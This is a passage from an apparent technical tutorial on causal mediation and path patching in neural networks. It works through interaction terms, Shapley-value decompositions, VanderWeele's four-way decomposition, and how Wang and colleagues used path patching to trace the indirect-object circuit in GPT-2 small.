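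### Three reasons why the effects fail to add up

**Interaction at a shared nonlinearity.** The paths fed by $x_2$ and $x_3$ meet inside $f_1$, and $(x_2 + x_3)^2 = x_2^2 + x_3^2 + 2x_2x_3$. The last term is zero unless both are switched, so no experiment that switches one path from the reference can detect it. The interaction is what remains of the joint effect after we subtract the separate ones:

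$$I = G_T(0,0,1,1) - G_T(0,0,1,0) - G_T(0,0,0,1) + G_T(0,0,0,0).$$

$I$ equals 2 for the square, −1 for the ceiling and −2 for the sign-reversing network. In each case, the switching effects sum to the total minus $I$ and the reverting effects sum to the total plus $I$, so the total is halfway between the two sums. This holds because only two paths interact here, and it can fail when three or more do.

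Vaidvanathan and colleagues also found such interactions in GPT-2's IOI circuit, and they prove a formula for the size of these interactions in smooth networks. The interaction between a component and its bypass equals the change in the component times the change in the bypass times the average curvature of the function from the residual stream to the output. In the network with the square, patching $f_0$ makes the component and its bypass each change $A$ by 1. The output $A^2 + A$ has second derivative 2, so the formula gives $1 \times 1 \times 2 = 2$. If everything downstream is linear up to a constant, the curvature and the interaction are both zero.

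Whether an interaction appears also depends on how we group the paths. If we switch $x_2$ and $x_3$ together, their joint effect is 4, and $4 + 1 + 1$ gives the correct total of 6. The network adds the output of $f_1$ to everything else, so nothing outside $f_1$ interacts with it. The effects don't add up only when we divide the effect of $f_1$ between the two paths that enter it.

When two paths interact, the effect of one depends on the state of the other. In the network with the square, switching $x_3$ adds 1 to the output if $x_2$ is 0 and 3 if $x_2$ is 1. The effect also depends on the reference input. If the reference is 1 and the counterfactual is 2, the input still changes by 1, but switching $x_3$ alone raises the output by $(2+1)^2 - (1+1)^2 = 5$.

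In the network with the ceiling, whether the effects add up depends on the choice of inputs. A change from 1 to 2 has no effect through $f_1$, which is already at its maximum. The two remaining paths contribute 1 each, which add up to the total effect of 2. An experimenter who finds additivity on one set of prompts therefore can't assume it for another.

Even in a linear network, effects can fail to add up if we measure edges or components instead of whole paths. Let $f_0(u) = u$ and $f_1(u) = u$. Then $G_T = x_0 + x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, the total effect is 4, and every path contributes 1 from any baseline. Each of the six edges in the graph with $A$ lies on two paths, so it has an effect of 2. The edge effects sum to 12, three times the total, because the sum counts each path once for every edge it contains.

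Component effects overlap as well. In this linear network, patching $f_0$ alone has an effect of 2, and so does patching $f_1$ alone. These sum to the correct total of 4 only because two errors cancel. The sum counts the path through both layers twice and leaves out the direct path.

We avoid double counting if we choose edges so that every path crosses exactly one of them. The edges $A \to Y$ and $f_1 \to Y$ meet this condition, as do $x \to A$ and $x \to f_0$. In the linear network, both pairs give $2 + 2 = 4$. With the square, the edges into the output still give the right answer, $2 + 4 = 6$, but the edges out of the input give only $2 + 2 = 4$, because the changes they carry interact later in $f_1$.

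### Reversing one of the changes

Pearl's Theorem 3 is the relation given earlier, which subtracts the direct effect of the reverse change from the indirect effect. It holds for any network, however nonlinear, and the proof takes one line. With $x^*$ as the reference, $x$ as the counterfactual and $Z$ as the mediator, we add and subtract the mixed outcome $Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}$:

$$Y_x - Y_{x^*} = \underbrace{\big(Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}\big)}_{\text{NIE}(x^* \to x)} + \underbrace{\big(Y_x - Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}\big)}_{-\text{NDE}(x \to x^*)}.$$

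The second bracket contains the direct effect of going back from $x$ to $x^*$ while the mediator stays at its counterfactual value, with the sign reversed. If we add and subtract $Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}$ instead, the roles are exchanged:

$$\text{TE}(x^* \to x) = \text{NDE}(x^* \to x) - \text{NIE}(x \to x^*).$$

In the network with the square, let the mediator be the output of $f_0$. The indirect effect switches $x_1$ and $x_3$ together, which gives $1^2 + 1 = 2$. The direct effect switches $x_0$ and $x_2$ and is also 2. Their sum is 4, which is 2 less than the total effect of 6 because it omits the interaction. To measure the direct effect in reverse, we start from the fully switched run and switch $x_0$ and $x_2$ back. The output falls from 6 to 2, so the reverse direct effect is −4. Subtracting it from the indirect effect gives the total effect, $2 - (-4) = 6$.

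The theorem requires us to measure one effect from the reference run and the other from the fully switched run, so that their sum includes the interaction exactly once. The sum would omit the interaction if we measured both effects from the reference run, and would count it twice if we measured both from the fully switched run.

### Switching the paths in sequence

The two versions of the theorem correspond to two orders of switching. In the first version we switch the mediator and then the direct part, and in the second we do the opposite. The same procedure works for any number of paths. Start from the reference run, switch the paths one after another without reverting any, and credit each path with the change that occurs when its turn comes. If $v_k$ is the output after $k$ switches, the credits for $n$ paths sum to

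$$(v_1 - v_0) + (v_2 - v_1) + \dots + (v_n - v_{n-1}) = v_n - v_0.$$

The intermediate outputs cancel, so the credits always sum to the total effect, but each path's credit can depend on the order. In the network with the square, the order $x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3$ gives credits of 1, 1, 1 and 3. If $x_3$ comes before $x_2$, then $x_3$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 3. Whichever of the two comes later gets the whole interaction, and there is no basis in the network for choosing one order over the other.

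One response is to average over all the orders. The average credit is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players who produced it together. If $v(S)$ is the output after switching the set of paths $S$, the Shapley value of path $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

With the square, this gives 1, 1, 2 and 2 for $x_0$, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, which sum to 6. With the ceiling, it gives 1, 1, ½ and ½, which sum to 3. In both pairs of interacting paths, each path gets half of the interaction.

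In the sign-reversing network, the Shapley values are 1, −1, 0 and 0. Each path through $f_1$ contributes +1 if it is patched before the other and −1 if it is patched after, so its average is zero. These zeros are a fair division of the total, but they would mislead a researcher who wanted to know whether either path can change the output, because patching either one alone does change it.

### Counting the decompositions

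Statisticians encountered the same problem in medical data. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, considered a cause $X$ with two mediators, the first of which affects the second. They write the outcome as

$$Y\big(x,\; M_1(x'),\; M_2(x'',\, M_1(x'''))\big).$$

This expression has the same structure as Treeify. With $f_0$ as $M_1$ and $f_1$ as $M_2$, the four conditions $x, x', x'', x'''$ are the four copies $x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3$.

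To define the effect of one path, we have to fix the other three copies, which we can do in $2^3 = 8$ ways. The four paths therefore have 32 possible effects in total. Choosing one of the eight effects for each path and adding them gives $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible sums, and Daniel and colleagues show that exactly 24 of these equal the total effect in general.

We can confirm this number by treating the 16 settings of the four copies as the corners of a four-dimensional cube. Each effect is the difference in output between two neighbouring corners. The outputs at the intermediate corners cancel, regardless of what the network computes, only if the four differences form a continuous route from "none switched" to "all switched". Each route is an order of switching the four paths, and there are $4! = 24$ orders.

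In a particular network, more of the sums can be correct by coincidence. With the square, half of the 4,096 sums equal 6, because $x_0$ and $x_1$ don't interact with anything, so all eight versions of each one's effect are the same. A quarter of the sums equal 4, and a quarter equal 8.

A chain of $n$ mediators has $2^n$ paths and $(2^n)!$ decompositions, so three mediators give 40,320 decompositions. For two mediators, Daniel and colleagues also define summary effects that average the 24 decompositions. The versions of a path's effect with all other paths at the reference, or all at the counterfactual, get a weight of 1/4 each, and the six mixed versions get 1/12 each. These are the Shapley weights for four players, although the paper doesn't use that name. Daniel and colleagues know of no intuitive interpretation for these averages when there is more than one mediator, and they advise reporting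 how much the eight versions differ.

How much the choice matters depends on the data. Daniel and colleagues analysed 1,275 men in the Russian city of Izhevsk, with body mass index and GGT, a liver enzyme, as the mediators. They estimated that heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by 7.63 mmHg. In their main analysis, the eight versions of the direct effect ranged only from 5.07 to 5.25 mmHg. The versions of the effect through GGT alone ranged from 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg, and all 24 decompositions led to the same conclusion.

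Estimates from a different dataset were much less stable. *Mediation analysis with multiple mediators* (De Stavola, Daniel and colleagues, 2014) examined how a mother's being underweight before pregnancy affected eating-disorder symptoms in her adolescent daughter, with birth weight and childhood growth as mediators. The sizes of the path effects varied widely across the 24 decompositions. The protective effect through childhood growth was consistent, but reporting only one decomposition would have made its size seem more precise than it was. A model without nonlinear terms did not reveal the variation.

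$M_1$ is a recanting witness here, so even under strong assumptions Daniel and colleagues could identify only 8 of the 32 effects from the medical data, those in which $M_1$ takes the same value wherever it occurs. For the other 24, they had to assume how strongly a person's $M_1$ under one condition correlates with that person's $M_1$ under the other. In a network, we can compute all 32 effects from the outputs at the 16 settings.

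Daniel and colleagues also suggest a coarser division that merges the path through both mediators with one of the others. In the network with the square, merging the path through both with the path through $f_1$ alone gives effects of 1, 1 and 4, which sum to the total. Merging it with the path through $f_0$ alone gives 1, 1 and 2, and the interaction is still missing, because merging only helps when it puts the interacting paths in the same group.

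### Giving the interaction its own term

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed a decomposition that leaves the interaction undivided. For a single mediator $Z$, it splits the total effect into four terms, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes as differences between outcomes. In the notation of Pearl's theorem, with $z$ for a fixed mediator level that the researcher chooses, the terms are:

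$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{controlled direct effect} &= Y_{x,\,z} - Y_{x^*,\,z}\\
\text{reference interaction} &= \big(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}\big) - \big(Y_{x,\,z} - Y_{x^*,\,z}\big)\\
\text{mediated interaction} &= \big(Y_x - Y_{x^*}\big) - \big(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}\big) - \big(Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}\big)\\
\text{pure indirect effect} &= Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}
\end{aligned}
$$

The natural direct effect is the sum of the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction. The pure indirect effect is Pearl's natural indirect effect. The mediated interaction is the rest of the total effect, and it can be nonzero only if the cause changes the mediator.

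For the network with the square, let $Z$ be the output of $f_0$ again. Its value in the reference run is 0. If $z$ is also 0, the four terms are 2, 0, 2 and 2, in the order listed. The reference interaction is 0 because the mediator already equals $z$ in the reference run. If $z$ is 1, the terms are 4, −2, 2 and 2. Both sets sum to 6, and the mediated interaction is 2 in both.

The natural choice of $z$ for patching experiments is therefore the activation from the reference run, which leaves three terms, the direct effect, the indirect effect and the mediated interaction. An experimenter who instead fixes a component at zero or at a dataset average measures a controlled direct effect, and the reference interaction is then generally not zero.

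As Daniel and colleagues note, choosing between the two exact sums for a single mediator means assigning the mediated interaction to either the direct or the indirect effect. Reporting the interaction separately avoids that choice and requires outputs from only four runs: the reference run, the fully switched run and the two mixed runs. With four separate paths, the same approach requires all 16 settings and produces up to 11 interaction terms, one for every set of two or more paths. In the network with the square, the interaction between $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 2 and the other ten are zero.

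## From attention head to output: path patching in the indirect object study

Wang and colleagues traced the Mary and John behaviour backwards through GPT-2 small. They looked first for the heads that act on the logits directly, then for the heads that influence those, and continued back to the names in the sentence. They found a circuit of 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from 0. S1 and S2 are the two occurrences of the repeated name (John), and END is the last token, "to", where the model makes its prediction.

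| Class | Heads | Writes at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after S1 | Copy information about John to the next token |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Attend to S1 and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Give the same signal by attending to the token after S1 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Attend to S2 and turn the Name Movers' attention away from John |
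| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Attend to Mary and raise the logit of that name |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Attend to Mary and lower the logit of that name |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Mixed; as a group, take over when the Name Movers are knocked out |

The circuit contains no MLPs. The task requires moving information between positions, which only attention heads do, so Wang and colleagues concentrated on the heads and left the MLPs for later work. This decision also shaped how they defined a direct effect.

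### The four passes

Suppose we want to know how head 9.9 affects the logits directly. The reference input is the Mary and John sentence, and the counterfactual input is the matching pABC sentence. The sender is head 9.9 at END. The receiver is the final state of the residual stream at END, which the last layer norm and the unembedding (the matrix that turns the stream into logits) convert into a prediction. The algorithm then has four passes:

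1. Run the model on the counterfactual input and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the reference input, store the output of every head, and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the reference input again. Overwrite the sender with its output from pass 1 and every other head with its output from pass 2. Let the MLPs and layer norms recompute, and save the value that the receiver takes.
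4. Run it on the reference input once more, overwriting only the receiver with the saved value. Let everything after the receiver recompute, and record the logit difference.

The effect for this pair of sentences is the result of pass 4 minus the result of pass 2. Wang and colleagues averaged the effect over more than 200 pairs.

Freezing makes a difference only in the layers after the sender's. Earlier heads and the other heads in layer 9 never receive the altered output, so they would keep their reference values anyway. The 24 heads in layers 10 and 11 would change in response to it, so pass 3 holds them at their reference values.

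Pass 4 is redundant when the receiver is the logits. Pass 3 already ends with the altered residual stream at END, and converting that stream into logits gives the same logits as inserting it into a fresh run. Pass 4 is needed when the receiver is the query, key or value input of a later head, because the model must then recompute the outputs of that head and the components that depend on it.

### What counts as direct

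Wang and colleagues treat a path as direct if it doesn't pass through another attention head, though it may pass through any number of MLPs. A change that goes from head 9.9 to the logits through the layer 10 MLP therefore counts as direct, but one that goes through head 10.7 does not.

We can write the effect out in full. Let $\Delta = h(x) - h(x^*)$ be the change in the sender's output at END, where $x^*$ is the reference input and $x$ the counterfactual. Let $s_9$, $s_{10}$ and $s_{11}$ be the states of the residual stream that the MLPs in layers 9 to 11 read in the reference run, and let $m_\ell$ stand for the MLP in layer $\ell$ together with the layer norm before it. In pass 3, the outputs of the MLPs change by

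$$
\begin{aligned}
\delta_9 &= m_9(s_9 + \Delta) - m_9(s_9),\\
\delta_{10} &= m_{10}(s_{10} + \Delta + \delta_9) - m_{10}(s_{10}),\\
\delta_{11} &= m_{11}(s_{11} + \Delta + \delta_9 + \delta_{10}) - m_{11}(s_{11}).
\end{aligned}
$$

If $r$ is the final state of the stream in the reference run and $F$ converts that state into a logit difference, the direct effect is

$$F(r + \Delta + \delta_9 + \delta_{10} + \delta_{11}) - F(r).$$

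The change can go through or around each of the three MLPs, so $2^3 = 8$ of the 1,352 routes from a layer 9 head to the logits are direct. A layer 10 head has 4 direct routes out of 52. A layer 11 head has only 2 routes, through the last MLP or around it, and both are direct.

The algorithm switches the eight routes together, so the result includes any interaction among them but doesn't show how much each one contributes. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) makes this point about path patching in general and presents a method that removes one complete path at a time.

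Freezing the other heads also prevents the change from reaching another position, so anything a head writes before END has a direct effect of exactly zero on the prediction. The Duplicate Token Heads act earlier, at S2, so this experiment could not have found them, however much the model depends on them.

### The same quantity in Pearl's terms

In Pearl's definition, the cause is the whole prompt, which switches from the IOI sentence to the pABC sentence. The chosen edges $g$ include every edge on a route from the prompt to the sender. They also include the edges from the sender to the later MLPs and the final stream, the edges between those MLPs, and the edges from those MLPs to the final stream. All other edges carry reference values.

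Every path in $g$ runs through the sender, but each component before the sender needs two values. Head 8.6, for example, is a recanting witness because it passes its pABC value to head 9.9 and its reference value to everything else. Pass 1 supplies the pABC values, and pass 3 supplies the reference values.

Pass 1 is an ordinary run on the counterfactual sentence, so all paths into the sender take their counterfactual values together. The measured effect therefore includes every change that the new names cause in 9.9, whether in which position the head attends to or in what it copies from there. If an S-Inhibition Head stops directing 9.9's attention to Mary, the result is counted as part of 9.9's direct effect.

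### The five heads with large effects

Wang and colleagues ran this experiment for every head at END. Only a few, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally push the model towards the correct name. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so these two normally push the model away from that name.

The effects alone don't show how the heads favour the correct name. A head could raise Mary's logit by copying the name from earlier in the sentence, or it could detect that John is the wrong answer and lower John's logit. Wang and colleagues therefore examined the attention patterns and found that the three helpful heads placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. Across 500 sentences, the more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above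 0.81.

They also tested whether the heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into logits. This simulates the head's output if it attended only to that name. For each of the three heads, the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the other two heads, they ran the same test with the sign of the output reversed, and the rate was 98%, compared with an average of 12%. Based on these tests and the path effects, they named the first three heads "Name Movers" and the other two "Negative Name Movers".

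In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the procedure on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They too recomputed the MLPs, and they found a group of Name Movers in the later layers. They also found a negative head, 19.1, which had the largest direct effect of any head. Unlike the negative heads in the smaller model, it attends to S2 and lowers the logit of the repeated name, which helps the model.

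They also used a different counterfactual, which kept both names and changed only who does the giving, so that the other name became the right answer. This choice affects the measured effect size. Suppose a Name Mover adds $c$ to the logit difference on the reference sentence. With a pABC counterfactual, its patched output promotes an unrelated name, and the logit difference falls by about $c$. With the names' roles exchanged, its patched output promotes John instead of Mary, and the logit difference falls by about $2c$. The two studies' effect sizes are therefore not directly comparable, even if the heads work in the same way.

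A list of heads with large effects also does not show how much of the direct influence those heads account for. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) measures this by dividing the sum of the absolute direct effects of heads with a recognisable copying role by the same sum for all heads. A low ratio would mean that much of the direct influence comes from heads whose function nobody has explained.

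### Freezing the MLPs as well

If we also freeze the MLPs in pass 3, $\delta_9$, $\delta_{10}$ and $\delta_{11}$ become zero. Only the edge from the head to the final stream remains, so the effect is $F(r + \Delta) - F(r)$. The difference between this number and the one Wang and colleagues measured is the part of the effect that depends on the MLPs.

No study appears to have measured that part for the Name Movers, or to have run all the possible freezing choices on the same IOI prompts. Wang and colleagues' knockouts, which replaced the MLPs' outputs with averages, provide some indirect evidence. Knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any other single MLP had little effect, but knocking out all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the later MLPs matter as a group. However, these knockouts remove everything the MLPs do, including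 work unrelated to the output of a Name Mover.

Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, later tested the whole circuit with causal scrubbing. This method replaces activations on all paths that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. When the MLPs could carry information along every path of the circuit, the logit difference was 1.85, about 50% of the original. When only direct links between the circuit's heads were left, it was 0.83, or 22%.

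The results varied greatly between sentences, with a standard deviation of 2.13 in both experiments. With 100 samples, that gives a standard error of about 0.21 for each average, so a drop of 1.02 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the second experiment also opened some paths into the circuit and closed others, so we can't attribute the entire drop to the MLPs. The drop still suggests that path patching with frozen MLPs would miss a substantial part of the communication within this circuit, but we can't tell from it whether this is also true of the last step, from the Name Movers to the logits.

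### Freezing the final layer norm: direct logit attribution

A cheaper method needs only the reference run. Direct logit attribution takes the output of a head, divides it by the scale $\sigma$ that the final layer norm used in that run, and projects it onto the difference between the unembedding vectors for the two names. If $u$ is that difference, with the fixed linear parts of the layer norm included, the score is

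$$\text{DLA}(h) = \frac{u \cdot h(x^*)}{\sigma}.$$

Unlike the direct effect, this attribution ignores the routes through MLPs, treats $\sigma$ as a constant, and compares the head's output with zero instead of with its output on a counterfactual sentence. A head that has the same output on the original and counterfactual sentences can therefore have a large attribution but a path effect of zero.

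To see what freezing the scale does on its own, let $D$ be the total change in the final stream and $\sigma'$ the scale after the change. Leaving out a constant offset, the change in the logit difference is

$$\frac{u \cdot (r + D)}{\sigma'} - \frac{u \cdot r}{\sigma} = \frac{u \cdot D}{\sigma'} + \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\frac{u \cdot r}{\sigma}.$$

The last term is the effect of rescaling everything else in the stream. If the layer norm is frozen, this term disappears and the effect is $u \cdot D / \sigma$. If the layer norm is recomputed, even a head that writes nothing about either name can have a direct effect, because increasing the stream's norm shrinks every contribution to the logits.

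The error can be large. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared direct logit attribution with the exact effect of subtracting a head's output from the final stream, measured on the logit of the correct next token over 1,000 passages of general text. In GPT-2 small, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the exact effect. In a version fine-tuned to work without layer norms, the discrepancy was zero, which confirms that layer norm caused it.

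For the IOI task, the error is probably smaller, because the rescaling term is proportional to the quantity we measure, which here is a logit difference. If the scale rises by 5%, a logit difference of 3.56 falls by about 0.17, while a single logit of 18, a typical value for the correct name in TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, falls by about 0.86. An error of 0.17 would hardly matter for a head with a large effect, but it could change the ranking of heads with small effects.

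Layer norm affects the exact size of a contribution more than its direction. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) computed which directions in the residual stream influence the output on several tasks, with and without accounting for layer norm. The cosine similarity between the two versions was never below 0.998. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared path patching with converting component outputs directly into logits, on a task where the model has to complete a year so that it is later than the one at the start of the sentence. Path patching reproduced the other method's findings, although the magnitudes differed.

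The TransformerLens demo applied direct logit attribution to eight IOI prompts. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 had large positive scores, and 10.7 and 11.10 had large negative ones. Among whole layers, only the attention layers contributed noticeably to the logit difference. This is mild evidence that the MLP routes matter little in the last step, but the scores cover only what the MLPs write in the reference run, and their output could still change when a Name Mover's output does.

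### Freezing no heads

If every head after the sender recomputes its output, the patch can act through all 1,352 routes from head 9.9. With the final stream as the receiver, the algorithm then reduces to ordinary activation patching.

Whether the later heads are frozen matters a great deal for head 9.9. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched this head with pABC activations without freezing anything, the logit difference fell by only 0.294 on average, ranking it 12th of the 144 heads. Wang and colleagues had found a large drop when the later heads were frozen. Both results can be correct, because the heads in layers 10 and 11 make up for much of the missing contribution when they are not frozen.

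Freezing the other heads makes no difference when patching a head in layer 11, because no attention layer follows. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that patching head 11.10 raised the logit difference by 0.83 on their 1,000 prompt pairs, so this is also the head's direct effect. Patching head 10.7 raised the logit difference by 1.25, but this total includes any effect that passed through the heads in layer 11.

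*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also searched for IOI heads with ordinary patching, using six combinations of corruption method and output measure. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. None of the six combinations detected 9.6 or 10.0. The table compares the two direct methods with the combination that replaced tokens with similar ones and measured the logit difference.

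| Head | Path patching to the logits, other heads frozen | Ordinary patching, nothing frozen | Direct logit attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (Induction) | No large effect | Helps | No large score |
| 8.6 (S-Inhibition) | No large effect | Helps | No large score |
| 9.6 (Name Mover) | Helps | Not detected | Helps |
| 9.9 (Name Mover) | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| 10.0 (Name Mover) | Helps | Not detected | Helps, less strongly |
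| 10.7 (Negative) | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts |
| 11.10 (Negative) | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts |

The columns use different prompts and counterfactuals, so freezing may not explain every disagreement between them, but the pattern is what we would expect from freezing. Ordinary patching picks out heads such as 5.5 and 8.6, which act through later heads, and misses two heads that write the answer directly.

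Leaving the other components unfrozen is a legitimate way to measure a head's effect along all paths. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to measure one head's influence on another, and states that its scores include paths through intermediate components and so don't establish direct communication between the heads.

### Do the direct effects add up?

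The direct effects of the heads count each path only once, unlike the effects measured by ordinary patching. The word "to" is the same in both sentences, so the change of names can reach END only through attention heads. Every path that carries this change has exactly one last head and counts only toward that head's direct effect. The 144 direct effects would therefore sum to the total effect if the changes from different heads didn't interact in the MLPs and the final layer norm.

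The sum of the separate drops should be compared with the total effect. We get the total effect by patching all 144 heads at once and recomputing the MLPs, because every component at END then gets the same input as in the pABC run. Vaidvanathan and colleagues did this and found that the logit difference fell by 3.68, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.15. Any gap between 3.68 and the sum would be interaction between the heads.

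### What a direct effect tells us about a head

On IOI sentences of these forms, the model favours Mary less when we replace head 9.9's output with its output for three unrelated names and hold all other heads' outputs fixed. This supports the claim that 9.9 contributes to the answer by a route that involves no later head.

We can't infer from this that the model would do much worse without 9.9, because the outputs of the later heads would also change. The loss of 0.294 better measures the effect of changing only this head and letting the rest of the model change in response.

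A head with a small direct effect can still be important. Head 5.5 ranks second when no heads are frozen, but it has little direct effect on the logits. Its signal that John is a repeat travels from S2 to the Name Movers through the S-Inhibition Heads. Wang and colleagues found this chain by keeping the same four passes and changing the receiver from the final stream to the inputs of the Name Movers.

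## Changing the receiver: queries, keys and values in the same circuit

To find out what the Name Mover Heads depend on, Wang and colleagues repeated the four passes with an input of those heads as the receiver. Pass 3 again keeps the other heads frozen while computing the receiver's new activation, but pass 4 recomputes the receiver's own head and the later heads. The result covers every path that leaves the sender, enters the chosen input without passing through another head, and then continues to the logits by any route.

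### Three inputs to one attention head

Suppose the sender's contribution to the residual stream at position $p$ changes by $\Delta$. Consider a later head that writes at END. Let $s_j = q \cdot k_j$ be its score for position $j$, and $A_j$ the attention weight that softmax computes from the scores. Leaving out layer norm, MLPs and a constant scaling of the scores, the change has these effects:

$$
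\begin{aligned}
\text{through the query } (p = \text{END}):&\quad s_j \to s_j + (W_Q\Delta)\cdot k_j \ \text{ for every } j\\
\text{through the key at } p:&\quad s_p \to s_p + q \cdot (W_K\Delta)\\
\text{through the value at } p:&\quad h \to h + A_p\, W_O W_V \Delta
\end{aligned}
$$

A changed query can alter the scores of all positions. A changed key at position $p$ alters only the score of $p$, which raises or lowers the attention that $p$ gets. A changed value at $p$ does not change the attention weights, but it alters what the head copies from $p$, in proportion to the attention that $p$ already gets.

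A sender can therefore affect one receiver and not another because of where it writes. An S-Inhibition Head writes to the residual stream at END, so it can change the query computed there. Nothing written at END can change the key and value at "Mary", because they are computed from the stream at "Mary", several tokens earlier.

The direction of $\Delta$ matters too, because $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ respond to different directions. If $W_V\Delta = 0$, the sender has no effect through the values, however large $\Delta$ is. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the model's weight matrices into small components and gives an example from the IOI circuit. Three components of head 8.6's output contribute most to the queries of the Negative Name Mover Head 11.10, while a fourth is not among the strong contributors.

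### From the Name Movers back to the names

Wang and colleagues chose the Name Movers' queries as the first new receiver. Patching heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 into these queries caused a significant drop in the logit difference. Patching all four at once made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" (S1) and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues named the four "S-Inhibition Heads" for this effect. On average, these heads place 0.51 of their attention on the second "John" (S2).

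The next receiver was the set of values that the S-Inhibition Heads read at S2. Four heads had a significant effect through these values: the Duplicate Token Heads 0.1 and 3.0 and the Induction Heads 5.5 and 6.9. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This requires the key at the token after S1 to carry information about S1. Patching into the Induction Heads' keys at that token revealed two main heads, 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mostly to the previous token.

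The table lists each receiver and the heads that Wang and colleagues found through it. "Helps" means that patching the head through that receiver lowered the logit difference.

| Receiver | Position | Helps | Hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final stream | END | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Name Movers' queries | END | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | None reported |
| Name Movers' keys and values | Names | Not tested | Not tested |
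| S-Inhibition Heads' queries | END | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| S-Inhibition Heads' keys | S2 | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | 0.1, 3.0 |
| S-Inhibition Heads' values | S2 | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 | None reported |
| Induction Heads' queries | S2 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Induction Heads' keys | Token after S1 | 2.2, 4.11 | None reported |

No head helps through more than one of these receivers. An experimenter who tested only the final residual stream would conclude that five heads do the task. One who then tested only queries would add the S-Inhibition Heads but miss the heads that detect the repetition.

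Wang and colleagues plot the effects of individual heads but print few of the values. They do print the logit difference that remains when they reduce the model to the circuit and then knock out a whole class of heads. It is 0.24 without the S-Inhibition Heads, 0.60 without the Duplicate Token Heads, 0.97 without the Induction Heads and 1.31 without the Previous Token Heads, compared with 3.56 for the full model. These figures combine the effects of every route within the circuit, so we can't attribute them to one receiver.

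### Helping through the values and hurting through the keys

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 appear in the table twice, with opposite signs. They help the model through the S-Inhibition Heads' values but hinder it through those heads' keys at the same position.

The formulas above suggest how both can be true. The values at S2 determine what the S-Inhibition Heads copy from S2 to END, where the signal that John is a repeat is useful. The keys at S2 determine how much attention S2 gets. If the output of heads 0.1 and 3.0 also lowers the attention score of S2, the S-Inhibition Heads copy less of the signal. Wang and colleagues report the reversed effect but no attention measurements for this experiment, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

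To see what happens when both inputs change, suppose the signal that reaches END is the attention weight times the value. In the reference run, the weight is 0.5 and the value is 1, so the signal is 0.5. Patching the sender into the value lowers the value to 0.6, and patching it into the key raises the weight to 0.6.

- Through the value alone, the signal becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, a change of −0.20.
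- Through the key alone, it becomes 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, a change of +0.10.
- Through both, it becomes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, a change of −0.14.

Someone who used the whole head as the receiver would see only the −0.14 and conclude that the sender helps a little. The separate key and value effects sum to −0.10, and the remaining −0.04 is an interaction between them, because the head multiplies attention weights by values. Key and value effects on the same head generally interact this way, even if everything after the head is linear.

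The experiment with the keys as the receiver also added three heads to the circuit. Head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1, but also noticeably to the tokens in between. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 attend to the token after S1, though 5.8 gives it a weight of less than 0.1. Wang and colleagues call these heads "fuzzy" and suggest that they amplify the position information from the other Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. The search would have missed all three if the values had been the only receiver.

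### What an untested receiver leaves open

Wang and colleagues did not test the Name Movers' values, because these heads appear simply to copy the name they attend to. They skipped the keys because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, so its key probably contains little task-specific information. This argument is reasonable for the key at "Mary", since the residual stream there depends only on the words up to that point, and no name has yet occurred twice. But it doesn't cover the key at S2, where the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads write. Their output could reduce the Name Movers' attention to S2 independently of the S-Inhibition Heads.

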